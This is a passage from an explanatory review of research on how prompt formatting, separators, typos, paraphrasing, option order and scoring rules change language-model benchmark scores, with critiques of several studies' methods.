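
Label preference is a less convincing explanation for the largest spread in the study, where LLaMA-2-70B scored 92% in one format and 4% in another on a task with a title, four sentences and two choices. A model that always picks the same choice can score 4% only if the other is correct 96% of the time. Otherwise, it must be consistently picking the wrong choice, which takes as much information as picking the right one. That could happen if the model did the reverse of the task, such as choosing the ending that fits a story when the instruction asks for the one that doesn't.

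### Why single edits predict little

Sclar and colleagues looked for simple rules, like "avoid colons", by changing one component of a format at a time. Accuracy changed by at least 5 points for 24% of these edits under answer matching and 11% under ranking.

The same formatting change helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8% on one task, but removing that space raised it from 41.8% to 61.6% on another. Changing the labels from upper to lower case raised accuracy by 10 points on a task about online comments and lowered it by 7 points on a task about passages.

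They also tested 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B and grouped the results by component. They counted two values of a component as different if the middle halves of their accuracy distributions didn't overlap. By this standard, the separator after a label made a difference in 43% of tasks, the numbering style in 45%, and capitals in only 3%. Capitals can matter a lot within a particular format, as the comments task shows, but knowing that a format uses them is almost no help in predicting its accuracy.

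Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy changes smoothly as edits accumulate. They made two successive edits to a format and measured accuracy for all three versions. They called a sequence monotonic if accuracy rose both times or fell both times. Two of the six possible orders of three different numbers are monotonic, so a random order would be monotonic 33.3% of the time. In the experiment, 32.4% of sequences were monotonic for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others.

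If each edit had its own fixed effect, equally likely to be positive or negative, about half of the sequences would be monotonic. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that a format's accuracy is the sum of its parts' separate effects. But each measurement used only 250 items, and most single edits change accuracy by less than 5 points. Differences that small could easily come out in the wrong order by chance, which would also push the share of monotonic sequences towards a third and could hide real structure among the small effects.

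Both explanations are reasons not to search for a good format by making one improvement at a time. FormatSpread therefore treats each format as a separate arm in a multi-armed bandit problem and doesn't assume that similar formats have similar scores.

### One character between examples

Su and colleagues studied a narrower change on later models. They varied only the character that separates few-shot examples, using a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and also tested GPT-4o on one benchmark. All of these models came out in 2024, so the results are historical too, although the paper dates from the autumn of 2025.

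The testing program they used normally puts a blank line between examples and a space before each answer. Their settings removed both, so with "#" as the separator, part of a prompt would look like this:

```
D. Oxide
Answer:D#Which of these gases is the lightest?
A. Helium
```

On MMLU, the highest and lowest scores were as follows.

| Model | Highest | Lowest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.98% (line break) | 33.68% (&) | 18.3 |
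| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.02% (!) | 40.05% ($) | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.16% (!) | 30.79% (?) | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.23% (!) | 64.18% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59% (@) | 32.97% (?) | 45.6 |

The row for Qwen uses the paper's full list of scores. Its summary gives a slightly higher minimum and a spread of 23.5.

GPT-4o's spread is the largest, but two separators account for most of it. It scored 33% with a question mark, 49% with a colon, and between 61% and 79% with the other 28 separators. Su and colleagues scored GPT-4o by answer matching and had to rewrite the matching rule because the original failed to extract the answers correctly, so some of the lowest scores may reflect answers that the new rule also missed.

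Adding a question mark may not be a harmless edit, because "Answer:D?" looks like it was written by someone who isn't sure of the answer. The question mark was the worst separator for Gemma on all three benchmarks in the study, and for both Llama models on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. "&" and "$" also did badly in some cases, though they don't suggest doubt.

The effect depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, spreads ranged from 1.8 points for Qwen to 10.5 for Gemma. Nearly all of Gemma's spread came from one unusually good result with the line break. On CommonsenseQA, spreads ranged from 5.1 points for Qwen to 40.0 for Llama 3.1 70B.

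Scale had mixed effects in Su and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it doesn't help. Llama 3.1 70B had a larger spread than the 8B model on CommonsenseQA and a smaller one on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The spread on MMLU was only about 2 points smaller, though, so a model almost nine times larger was still very sensitive.

They also claim that changing the separator can put any model in the lead, but Llama 3.1 8B never leads when it, Qwen and Gemma all use the same one. Qwen then has the best MMLU score with 25 of the 30 separators, and Gemma with the other five. Llama can come first only if each model gets a different separator, for instance a line break for Llama and a question mark for Gemma. Someone who wanted to mislead readers could choose separators this way, but a researcher who used one prompt for all the models would not do it by accident.

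The unusual prompts limit how far these numbers apply to ordinary tests. *Mind the Gap* reported almost 64% on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B with no examples, 12 points above the model's best score here. Examples should help a model, so crowding them together may have made them confusing, though the set-ups differ in other ways too. Su and colleagues note that they wanted a consistent procedure, not the best score from each model.

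To find out why the separator matters, Su and colleagues used a dictionary task, in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model has to return the value for a given key. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They estimated each key's influence with feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how the output changes. The correct key's score was 25% higher with a line break than with a space, a statistically significant difference.

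They take this to mean that a good separator steers attention to the relevant part of the prompt. That may be right, but a model that answers correctly has to depend on the correct key somehow, so the score would probably rise whatever made the model succeed. To show that attention is the cause, researchers would have to change it directly and check whether accuracy changes too.

The proposed remedy is an opening line that names the character separating the examples. Su and colleagues tested it on three models and three benchmarks, leaving out Gemma because it doesn't accept a separate system instruction. Average accuracy rose for every model on every benchmark. On MMLU, it rose by 14.2 points for Qwen but only about 3 for each Llama model. The largest gain was 27.9 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA.

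Higher averages did not always come with lower sensitivity. The spread narrowed in five of the nine cases and widened in the other four. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, it grew from 29 to 46 points, because naming the separator helped much more with some characters than with others. On that benchmark, the new line also specified that the questions would be multiple-choice, which the original prompt had not done. It is unclear which piece of information helped without a test of an opening line that doesn't name the separator.

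Su and colleagues also recommend the line break and the exclamation mark as separators that work well across their open models, but GPT-4o scored below its average with both.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a public set of instructions, once in the usual way and once with random separators in the chat template, and found no consistent benefit from the random ones. But after the usual training, the model had little sensitivity left to remove, since its MMLU scores with the 30 separators all fell between 57.0% and 58.1%. It was more accurate and far less sensitive to the choice of separator than the 8B model in the main experiment. Without scores for the 3B model before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the training or something else about the test made it robust.

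### Markdown, JSON and other layouts

Developers often divide a prompt into sections for the instructions, the examples and the question. Markdown marks sections with headings and lists. YAML uses indented labels, and JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, encloses text in quotation marks and brackets.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared these three layouts with plain text on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023. On MMLU, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. The newer of the two GPT-4 versions did better with Markdown, scoring 81.3% compared with 73.9% for JSON. The best layouts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlapped little, which fits the finding that good separators don't transfer well between models.

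The largest difference was on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. The older GPT-4 version solved 76.2% with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. He and colleagues read the JSON outputs and found that the model usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing any code, so the low score is a poor measure of its programming ability. The newer version scored between 82.9% and 86.6% in all four layouts.

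The wording also varied slightly between templates. In a task about financial documents, for example, the plain-text prompt gave its instructions in a paragraph, while the others split them into points with slightly different phrasing. Small differences in results between layouts could therefore come from the wording.

Three studies from 2026 are more current, though all appeared before September and so don't cover models released since then. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, using five templates intended to change only the format of the output. It padded the prompts to the same number of characters so that length wouldn't distort the comparison. Across 140,000 generated answers, sensitivity differed sharply between models. The study measured the range in accuracy separately from the range in how often a program could read the answer, a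 distinction that would have been useful for GPT-4's missing code.

In coding tasks, prompt layout may now have less effect on whether the program works. *PromptResponse* (2026) found no significant difference in test pass rates when the prompt was in JSON, YAML or Markdown. However, JSON and YAML made the text of repeated outputs significantly more similar than the baseline prompts did. The proposed reason is that their section headings are always the same, which gives the model a fixed reference point.

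*Structure-BiEval* (2026) examined how well 15 models handle structured data, which is related to prompt layout but not the same. Fourteen of them did better with JSON than with XML, which surrounds each piece of data with opening and closing tags. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 10.3% with XML and MiniMax-M1-80k lost 21.7%. The study attributes this to the large amount of code in the models' training data. In the earlier studies, by contrast, preferences for separators varied from model to model.

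## Rewording, misspelling and reordering

Brittlebench, the test suite that Romanou and colleagues built at Meta, also changes the words of the question, which the edits described so far leave alone. The models they tested include two commercial ones from 2025, whereas most earlier studies tested smaller open models.

### Brittlebench's edits, benchmarks and models

Brittlebench has 15 edits in four groups:

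- Word-level edits misspell words, delete small common words, join words together, split them, put spaces around punctuation, or scatter runs of spaces through the text.
- Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrase changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or anything the paraphrasing model likes.

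Some of these edits are severe, though all are meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. The edit that scatters spaces gives each character a 10% chance of being followed by one to ten spaces, which splits about a third of five-letter words.

Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The models are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, and open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. On the multiple-choice questions, the prompt let the model reason first and asked for the final letter inside a tag, which a program then read. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Opus 4.5 at temperature zero.

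The table gives zero-shot results averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The columns of numbers after the first show how many percentage points accuracy falls, relative to unedited prompts, under the worst edit in each group.

| Model | Unedited accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
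| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A typical edit lowers the score less than these worst cases do. Opus 4.5 loses 6.5 points to scattered spaces, 4.6 to deleted small words and 4.3 to typos, but under 2 points to each of the other three word-level edits. Its average loss across the six is 3.2 points. The word-level group also has twice as many edits as any other group, which gives it more chances to include one that causes a large drop.

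The results behind these averages differ widely between benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty, and the 95% interval for the word-level drop was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5. The intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the table which model is more sensitive to misspelled or broken words.

### Which edits matter

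Typos lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points on every model tested. When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typos for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily. The default setting produces far more typos than most people make, so the losses on ordinary messages are probably smaller.

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) also changed individual words, comparing random changes with polite and rude ones across seven models and three benchmarks. Politeness didn't improve accuracy for most models. Random words lowered accuracy more than mildly toxic ones in six of the seven models. GPT-5-nano's accuracy, for example, fell by 6.9% with random words and 2.8% with mildly toxic ones. Any odd word seems to disrupt the answer, so a fall in accuracy after an insult is weak evidence that the rudeness caused it.

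Padding mostly affects the open models. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 do slightly better with extra spaces around the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B is hurt mainly by quotation marks, which lower its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. With few-shot examples in the prompt, its accuracy falls from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, so a model that only got worse at answering shouldn't score 10.7%. Many of its outputs probably contained no letter that the program could read. With few-shot examples, Qwen3 8B's loss from quotation marks also grew, from 16.5 points to 27.3.

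Paraphrasing lowers scores little, if at all, for every model except GPT-5, and all three kinds of paraphrase raised the zero-shot scores of both Llama 3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the questions easier, either because the language became more standard or because models do better on text written by a model. Paraphrases written by people could be harder for the models.

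Ten of the 15 edits lower GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points each, though they have little in common. They include all the paraphrases, the persona and the spaces around punctuation. Adding those spaces lowers no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Since such different edits have nearly the same effect on GPT-5, I would look for a shared cause in how those runs were done or scored before concluding that it is sensitive to each of them.

 

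The effects can be much larger when a model has to produce more than a letter. On HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken spacing from the prompt into their programs, writing `numbe r` where the code needed `number`, and the programs failed to run. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could solve the problems. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only 4.5 points, and augmentation raised the Llama model's score by 11.8 points.

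Edits can also compound. When Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU with pairs of edits, some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45 points, far more than either edit did alone. Applying the same two edits in the opposite order could give quite different results.

### Separating hard items from unstable ones

The formula behind the brittleness score has a short derivation. As before, $q_i$ is the share of prompt versions under which item $i$ comes out right. The average of the $q_i$ is the overall accuracy, $p$, and since every result is 1 or 0, the total variance is $p - p^2$. Adding and subtracting the average of $q_i^2$ gives

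$$p - p^2 = \big[\operatorname{mean}(q_i) - \operatorname{mean}(q_i^2)\big] + \big[\operatorname{mean}(q_i^2) - p^2\big] = \operatorname{mean}\big(q_i(1-q_i)\big) + \operatorname{Var}(q_i).$$

The first term on the right measures change within items, and the second measures differences between items.

Suppose a model answers two items, each under four wordings. It gets one item right under all four wordings and the other under two, so $q_1 = 1$, $q_2 = 0.5$ and $p = 0.75$. The total variance is $0.75 - 0.5625 = 0.1875$. The variance between items is $0.0625$, because each $q_i$ lies 0.25 from the average. The variance within items is $(0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125$. This is two thirds of the total variance, so the brittleness score is 67%.

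The wording need not have caused that change, though. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of getting the second item right in any run, whatever the wording. One run per wording could easily produce two right answers and two wrong ones, and the calculation would again give 0.125. With many runs per wording, a researcher would see that each wording succeeds about half the time, and would assign the variance to a third term for differences between runs:

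$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{run}}.$$

Because each prompt was run only once, the estimate of $V_{\text{prompt}}$ also includes $V_{\text{run}}$, so it is an upper bound on the effect of these particular edits. Harsher edits would raise the estimate.

By this measure, the prompt accounts for roughly half the variance in most of the open models, large and small, and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. It accounts for over half on MMLU and GPQA, but differences between items dominate on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

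Romanou and colleagues attribute the MMLU and GPQA results to saturation: many models now know the material about equally well, so their reactions to the prompt account for more of the remaining variation. This is plausible for MMLU but less convincing for GPQA, whose questions are hard, because guessing also produces a high sensitivity score. A model that makes a new random guess among four options for each wording has $q_i$ near 0.25 on every item, so nearly all its variance is within items.

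### Changes in ranking

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each task before and after each edit, leaving out Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The ranking changed in 63% of cases, which would not happen if each edit lowered every model's score by the same amount.

The 63% counts any change in the rankings, including a swap between neighbouring models with nearly equal scores. Spearman's rank correlation measures how large the changes were. It is 1 for identical rankings, and with six models a single swap of neighbours lowers it to 0.94. In the zero-shot tests, spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91 and typos gave 0.82, so the order stayed mostly the same. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings more, with averages of 0.67 and 0.63. Few-shot examples made the rankings steadier, but even the mildest edits changed them in about half the tasks.

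### Reasoning before the answer

Garbling a question should matter less if the model restates the question correctly while working through it. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.5 with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They used three of the most damaging edits: typos, deleted small words and scattered spaces.

Reasoning made the model more accurate. Of 83,870 questions, the model answered 4.1% correctly only with reasoning and 1.7% correctly only without it. Reasoning made the model only slightly more robust to the edits, which lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%), a loss about 15% smaller.

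These accuracies are not comparable with the 78.6% in the table. The reasoning analysis leaves out every question where the program couldn't extract an answer, and it pools individual questions, whereas the table averages over six benchmarks. If unreadable answers counted as wrong in the table, they may account for part of the larger losses there.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the edit hasn't damaged the reasoning. GPT-5 scored the reasoning from 0 to 100. Its scores were two to three points lower after edits, and higher for reasoning that led to correct answers. However, GPT-5 was given the correct answer and instructed to ignore whether the model had got the question right. It may not have managed to ignore this, so the link between good reasoning and correct answers could be partly circular.

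Results for chain-of-thought prompting were less favourable in older models. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) measured how often a model's prediction on an altered input differed from its most common prediction. Averaged across GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2-13B and Flan-T5-11B, this rate rose from 22.6% to 27.0% with chain-of-thought prompting, although accuracy also rose slightly. The alterations did not have to preserve meaning, so some of the changed predictions may have been correct.

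Brittlebench ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so these results don't show how robust it is when it reasons at length. This section also has no results for large commercial models released after 2025.

### Rewording the instruction, and combining edits

Brittlebench paraphrases each question. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the questions fixed and rewords the instruction that comes with all of them. It covers 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the instructions and a person removed the bad ones, which left around 200 per task.

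To measure whether different instructions rank the models in the same order, they used Kendall's $W$. Each model's ranks under all the instructions are added up, and $S$ is the sum of the squared distances of these rank sums from their average. The more the instructions agree, the further apart the rank sums lie. $W$ is $S$ divided by its largest possible value:

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{12}\,m^2\,(n^3 - n),$$

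for $m$ instructions and $n$ models.

Suppose three models rank first, second and third under each of two instructions. Their rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, and $W = 1$. If the second instruction reverses the order, all three sums are 4, and $W = 0$.

On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, $W$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. The harder tasks came with an example of the expected output format and were given only to the 11 largest of the open models. Either difference could explain the better agreement.

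Changing a single word could greatly affect performance. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model of the same family, by 46%. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of instructions ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Chance may explain some of these reversals, because 200 instructions make 19,900 pairs and each instruction's score came from only 100 items.

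These models are now outdated, and Hua and colleagues attribute much of the reported effect of paraphrasing to scoring. But the small losses from paraphrasing in Brittlebench do not prove that the problem has gone away, because rewording a question is a different test from rewording an instruction.

People who write prompts choose the wording, layout and examples together, so *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied them in combination. It used six ways of numbering the options, seven separators between them, six orders of the options, 13 instructions, and either zero or five solved examples, for a total of 6,552 prompts per item. The dataset has more than 250 million model outputs. The main tests covered small open models, namely Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMoE.

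Habba and colleagues found that each kind of variation still affected accuracy when they averaged over all the others. For Mistral, the choice of instruction alone changed average accuracy by 8 points. Including solved examples consistently reduced the variation but left much of it. Some questions were answered correctly under every prompt and others under none, so "the model can't answer this question" can be given the stricter meaning that it fails under every prompt.

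The most extreme result was for OLMoE, which scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation. One of the six answer orders puts the correct option first in every item. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and close to zero with any order that always puts the correct option elsewhere. The range may therefore reflect a tendency to favor a particular option, such as the first, more than the joint effect of many small edits.

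Habba and colleagues also used the data to compare ways of finding a good prompt. Choosing the best numbering, the best separator and so on independently worked better than taking the best complete prompt seen so far, until the sample reached tens of millions of outputs. Sclar and colleagues had found that the effects of single formatting edits don't add up reliably. The two findings are compatible because the average score for a choice over thousands of prompts can be a useful guide even if it predicts any one prompt poorly, and the best score among many prompts tested on only a few examples each is often luck.

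### The order of solved examples

The order of few-shot examples in a prompt can change a model's answer to the next question. The examples are independent of each other, so all 120 possible orders of five examples should lead to the same answer. Yao Lu, Max Bartolo and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), and Lu, Schuff and Gurevych list that paper among several studies in which performance depended heavily on the choice and order of examples.

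Two orders of the same examples may not be fully equivalent, even when the correct answer is the same. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews labelled positive, negative, positive, negative. A reader might expect the fifth to be positive before reading it. If the two positive reviews come first and the two negative ones last, the same reader might expect another negative. Both orders pass Brittlebench's criterion because the correct answer depends only on the fifth review. But they suggest different patterns to anything that predicts text from what came before. A tester can reduce this problem by drawing a new random order for each item, which stops any one pattern from affecting the whole benchmark.

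Neither of the two large collections of edits, Brittlebench and DOVE, reorders examples. DOVE varies only whether examples are present.

### The order of answer options

Reordering the options doesn't change a multiple-choice question as long as each option makes sense alone and the answer key is updated to match. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for preferences for particular option letters in 20 models. For six of them, they report accuracy after moving the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU item. The models saw each item separately, without examples, so they could not learn that the correct letter was always the same. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the six.

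| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA 30B favoured option A, while Falcon favoured D. On 1,000 items with the correct answers divided equally among the letters, LLaMA 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. It overtook GPT-3.5 when every correct answer was A.

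A model that favours A may be responding to the letter or to the first position. To try to separate these explanations, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A and C from top to bottom, and separately removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. They measured the preference by computing accuracy separately for items whose correct answer was A, B, C or D and taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies. A model without a preference would score near zero.

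For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. Its accuracy was almost unchanged without letters, at 66.7%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the preference is mainly for letters. The evidence is strong for GPT-3.5 but less clear for the open models. LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B kept a pronounced preference without letters, and LLaMA-2 70B's preference grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Removing the letters also changed how the open models were scored, from ranking single letters to ranking whole options, so the two conditions differ in more than the labels.

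The preferences weren't stable, either. LLaMA 30B avoided C in the zero-shot test but favoured it when the prompt contained five examples. Models of different sizes in the same family preferred different letters, despite having the same training data. Chain-of-thought prompting and an instruction to consider the options without bias made little difference to GPT-3.5's preferences.

Follow-up work has found preferences in later models too, and these again differ from model to model. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models writing multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put the correct answer at B, and nearly every model put it at D too rarely. When the options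 had no letters, the models put the correct answer first much more often, so the letters reduced a position preference in this task. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but this result is a reason not to extend Zheng and colleagues' conclusion to every task with multiple-choice options.

*PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that got 84% of 50 questions right but chose D 22 times, although the correct answers seemed to be spread about evenly. The developers asked each question again with the option texts in different places and took a majority vote. On a separate set of questions, this corrected two answers and introduced no errors. The method couldn't show whether the system preferred the letter D or the last place, because the last option was always labelled D.

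Correcting for a model's preference for certain answer letters doesn't stop its answers from changing when the options are reordered. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separates how often answers change from how strongly the answers that change lean towards particular letters. The lean closely matched each model's general letter preference, which the study estimated from a small separate sample of items. Dividing that preference out of the probabilities reduced the lean, but the answers changed almost as often as before. Letter preference therefore helps explain which option a model switches to, but much of the switching has some other cause.

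## How scoring and averaging affect measured sensitivity

A benchmark score can change because the model's answers change, because the scoring rule treats equally good answers differently, or by chance. Hua and colleagues argued in September 2025 that scoring rules produced much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to the models. If they are right, many of the large score spreads in those studies are poor evidence of how models behave.

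### The argument that scoring is to blame

Hua's team tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared a conventional scoring rule with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional rule was probability ranking, which they applied only to the open models.

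The difference was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With probability ranking, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation was about half a point.

Guessing gets about 25% on these questions, so under at least one template the probabilities showed no sign of knowledge that Gemma-2 clearly had when it wrote out its answers. The wording of the templates may explain this. One tells the model to begin its reply with "I have chosen option", so the next token is probably "I". Ranking would then compare the probabilities of four labels when the model wouldn't write any of them, and small, possibly meaningless differences between them would decide the answer.

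The scoring method also affected how the models ranked. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between model rankings under different templates, where 1 means that every template ranked the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Conventional rule | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
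| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, has short factual questions and no conventional scoring rule. The judge gave a correlation of 0.81 there.

Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, to check whether newer models were just more robust than the ones in earlier studies. Its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points with the conventional rule to 1.8 with the judge, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. They conclude that the variation had always been an artifact of scoring.

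### What changed besides the scoring

On multiple-choice questions, switching from ranking to the judge changed both the scorer and the output being scored, which went from option probabilities to written answers. The results therefore show that the written answers were steadier than the option probabilities, but not that a judge was necessary. A simple program that looked for the chosen option in the written answer might have done just as well.

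NarrativeQA and MATH allow a cleaner comparison because both scoring methods are applied to generated text. On NarrativeQA, the conventional rule measured word overlap with the reference answer, and using the judge instead raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. The templates for this benchmark differ a lot in style (one imitates a game show, another a military briefing), and a model that picks up some of that style may lose word overlap while still giving the right answer. On MATH, the conventional rule used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions and gave almost the same result as the judge, which suggests that a well-designed rule can be enough.

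The rankings were also less stable among the open models than the correlations for all seven models suggest. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the three commercial models all averaged above 93% and the open ones between 83% and 90%, so nearly any template will rank the commercial models highest. Among the four open models, the correlation on GPQA was only 0.50 even with the judge, which is lower than the 0.6 that results from swapping the top two models and also the bottom two. Some of this instability may be due to chance, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and models with similar scores can easily change places.

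Using FormatSpread, Sclar and colleagues found large spreads under both probability ranking and answer matching. Neither rule involves a judge, so this doesn't refute the argument, and some of the evidence supports it. They also measured how often a model's output matched any of the permitted answers, right or wrong. Across tasks and formats, the correlation between this rate and accuracy was 0.64 to 0.76 for the two smaller LLaMA-2 models and 0.93 to 0.96 for the Falcon models. Many of Falcon's failures under answer matching were therefore outputs that didn't match any option. A judge could have accepted those that gave the right answer in other words, but not those that gave no answer.

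The objection to ranking applies less to FormatSpread. Its prompts included solved examples in which the label came right after the answer field, so the ranking compared labels at a point where the model had been shown to put one. The ranking was still imperfect, as the conflicting results for task280 show.

Sclar and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-7B on 17 tasks that require a full sentence, such as continuing a story. They scored the answers with BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network and so tolerates some differences in wording. With five solved examples, the spread across ten formats was at least 9 points on a quarter of the tasks. This is some evidence that formats changed the content of the answers, although such scores are noisy and can differ between equally good sentences.

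The two studies also used different edits. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates vary the instruction, option labels, brackets and colons together. None changes a separator alone or contains deliberate typos, so their results can't explain why typos lowered every model's accuracy in Brittlebench, where the models wrote out their answers.

### Model judges have prompts too

Hua and colleagues had three students check a sample of the answers, and the students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.92 overall. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students also agreed with each other least on that benchmark.

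Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge made little difference to the results, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. If both judges scored the same answers, most of the 2.0 points came from the judging, so a judge can add variation as well as remove it.

The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 differently worded judging prompts and kept the tested models' prompts unchanged. The ranking of four models of similar ability changed in 36% of the judging prompts. Some judging prompts consistently led to higher or lower scores for all four models. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, have since introduced a benchmark for this sensitivity.

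These judges rated the quality of open-ended responses. Checking an answer against a known correct one is easier, so 36% is probably too high an estimate of the risk for a judge like the one in the artifact study.

### Stable averages and changing answers

Gains and losses on different items can cancel out, so a small standard deviation of accuracy doesn't show that the answers were stable.

The human checks by Hua and colleagues illustrate this. The table breaks down their overall figure of 73% by benchmark.

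| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
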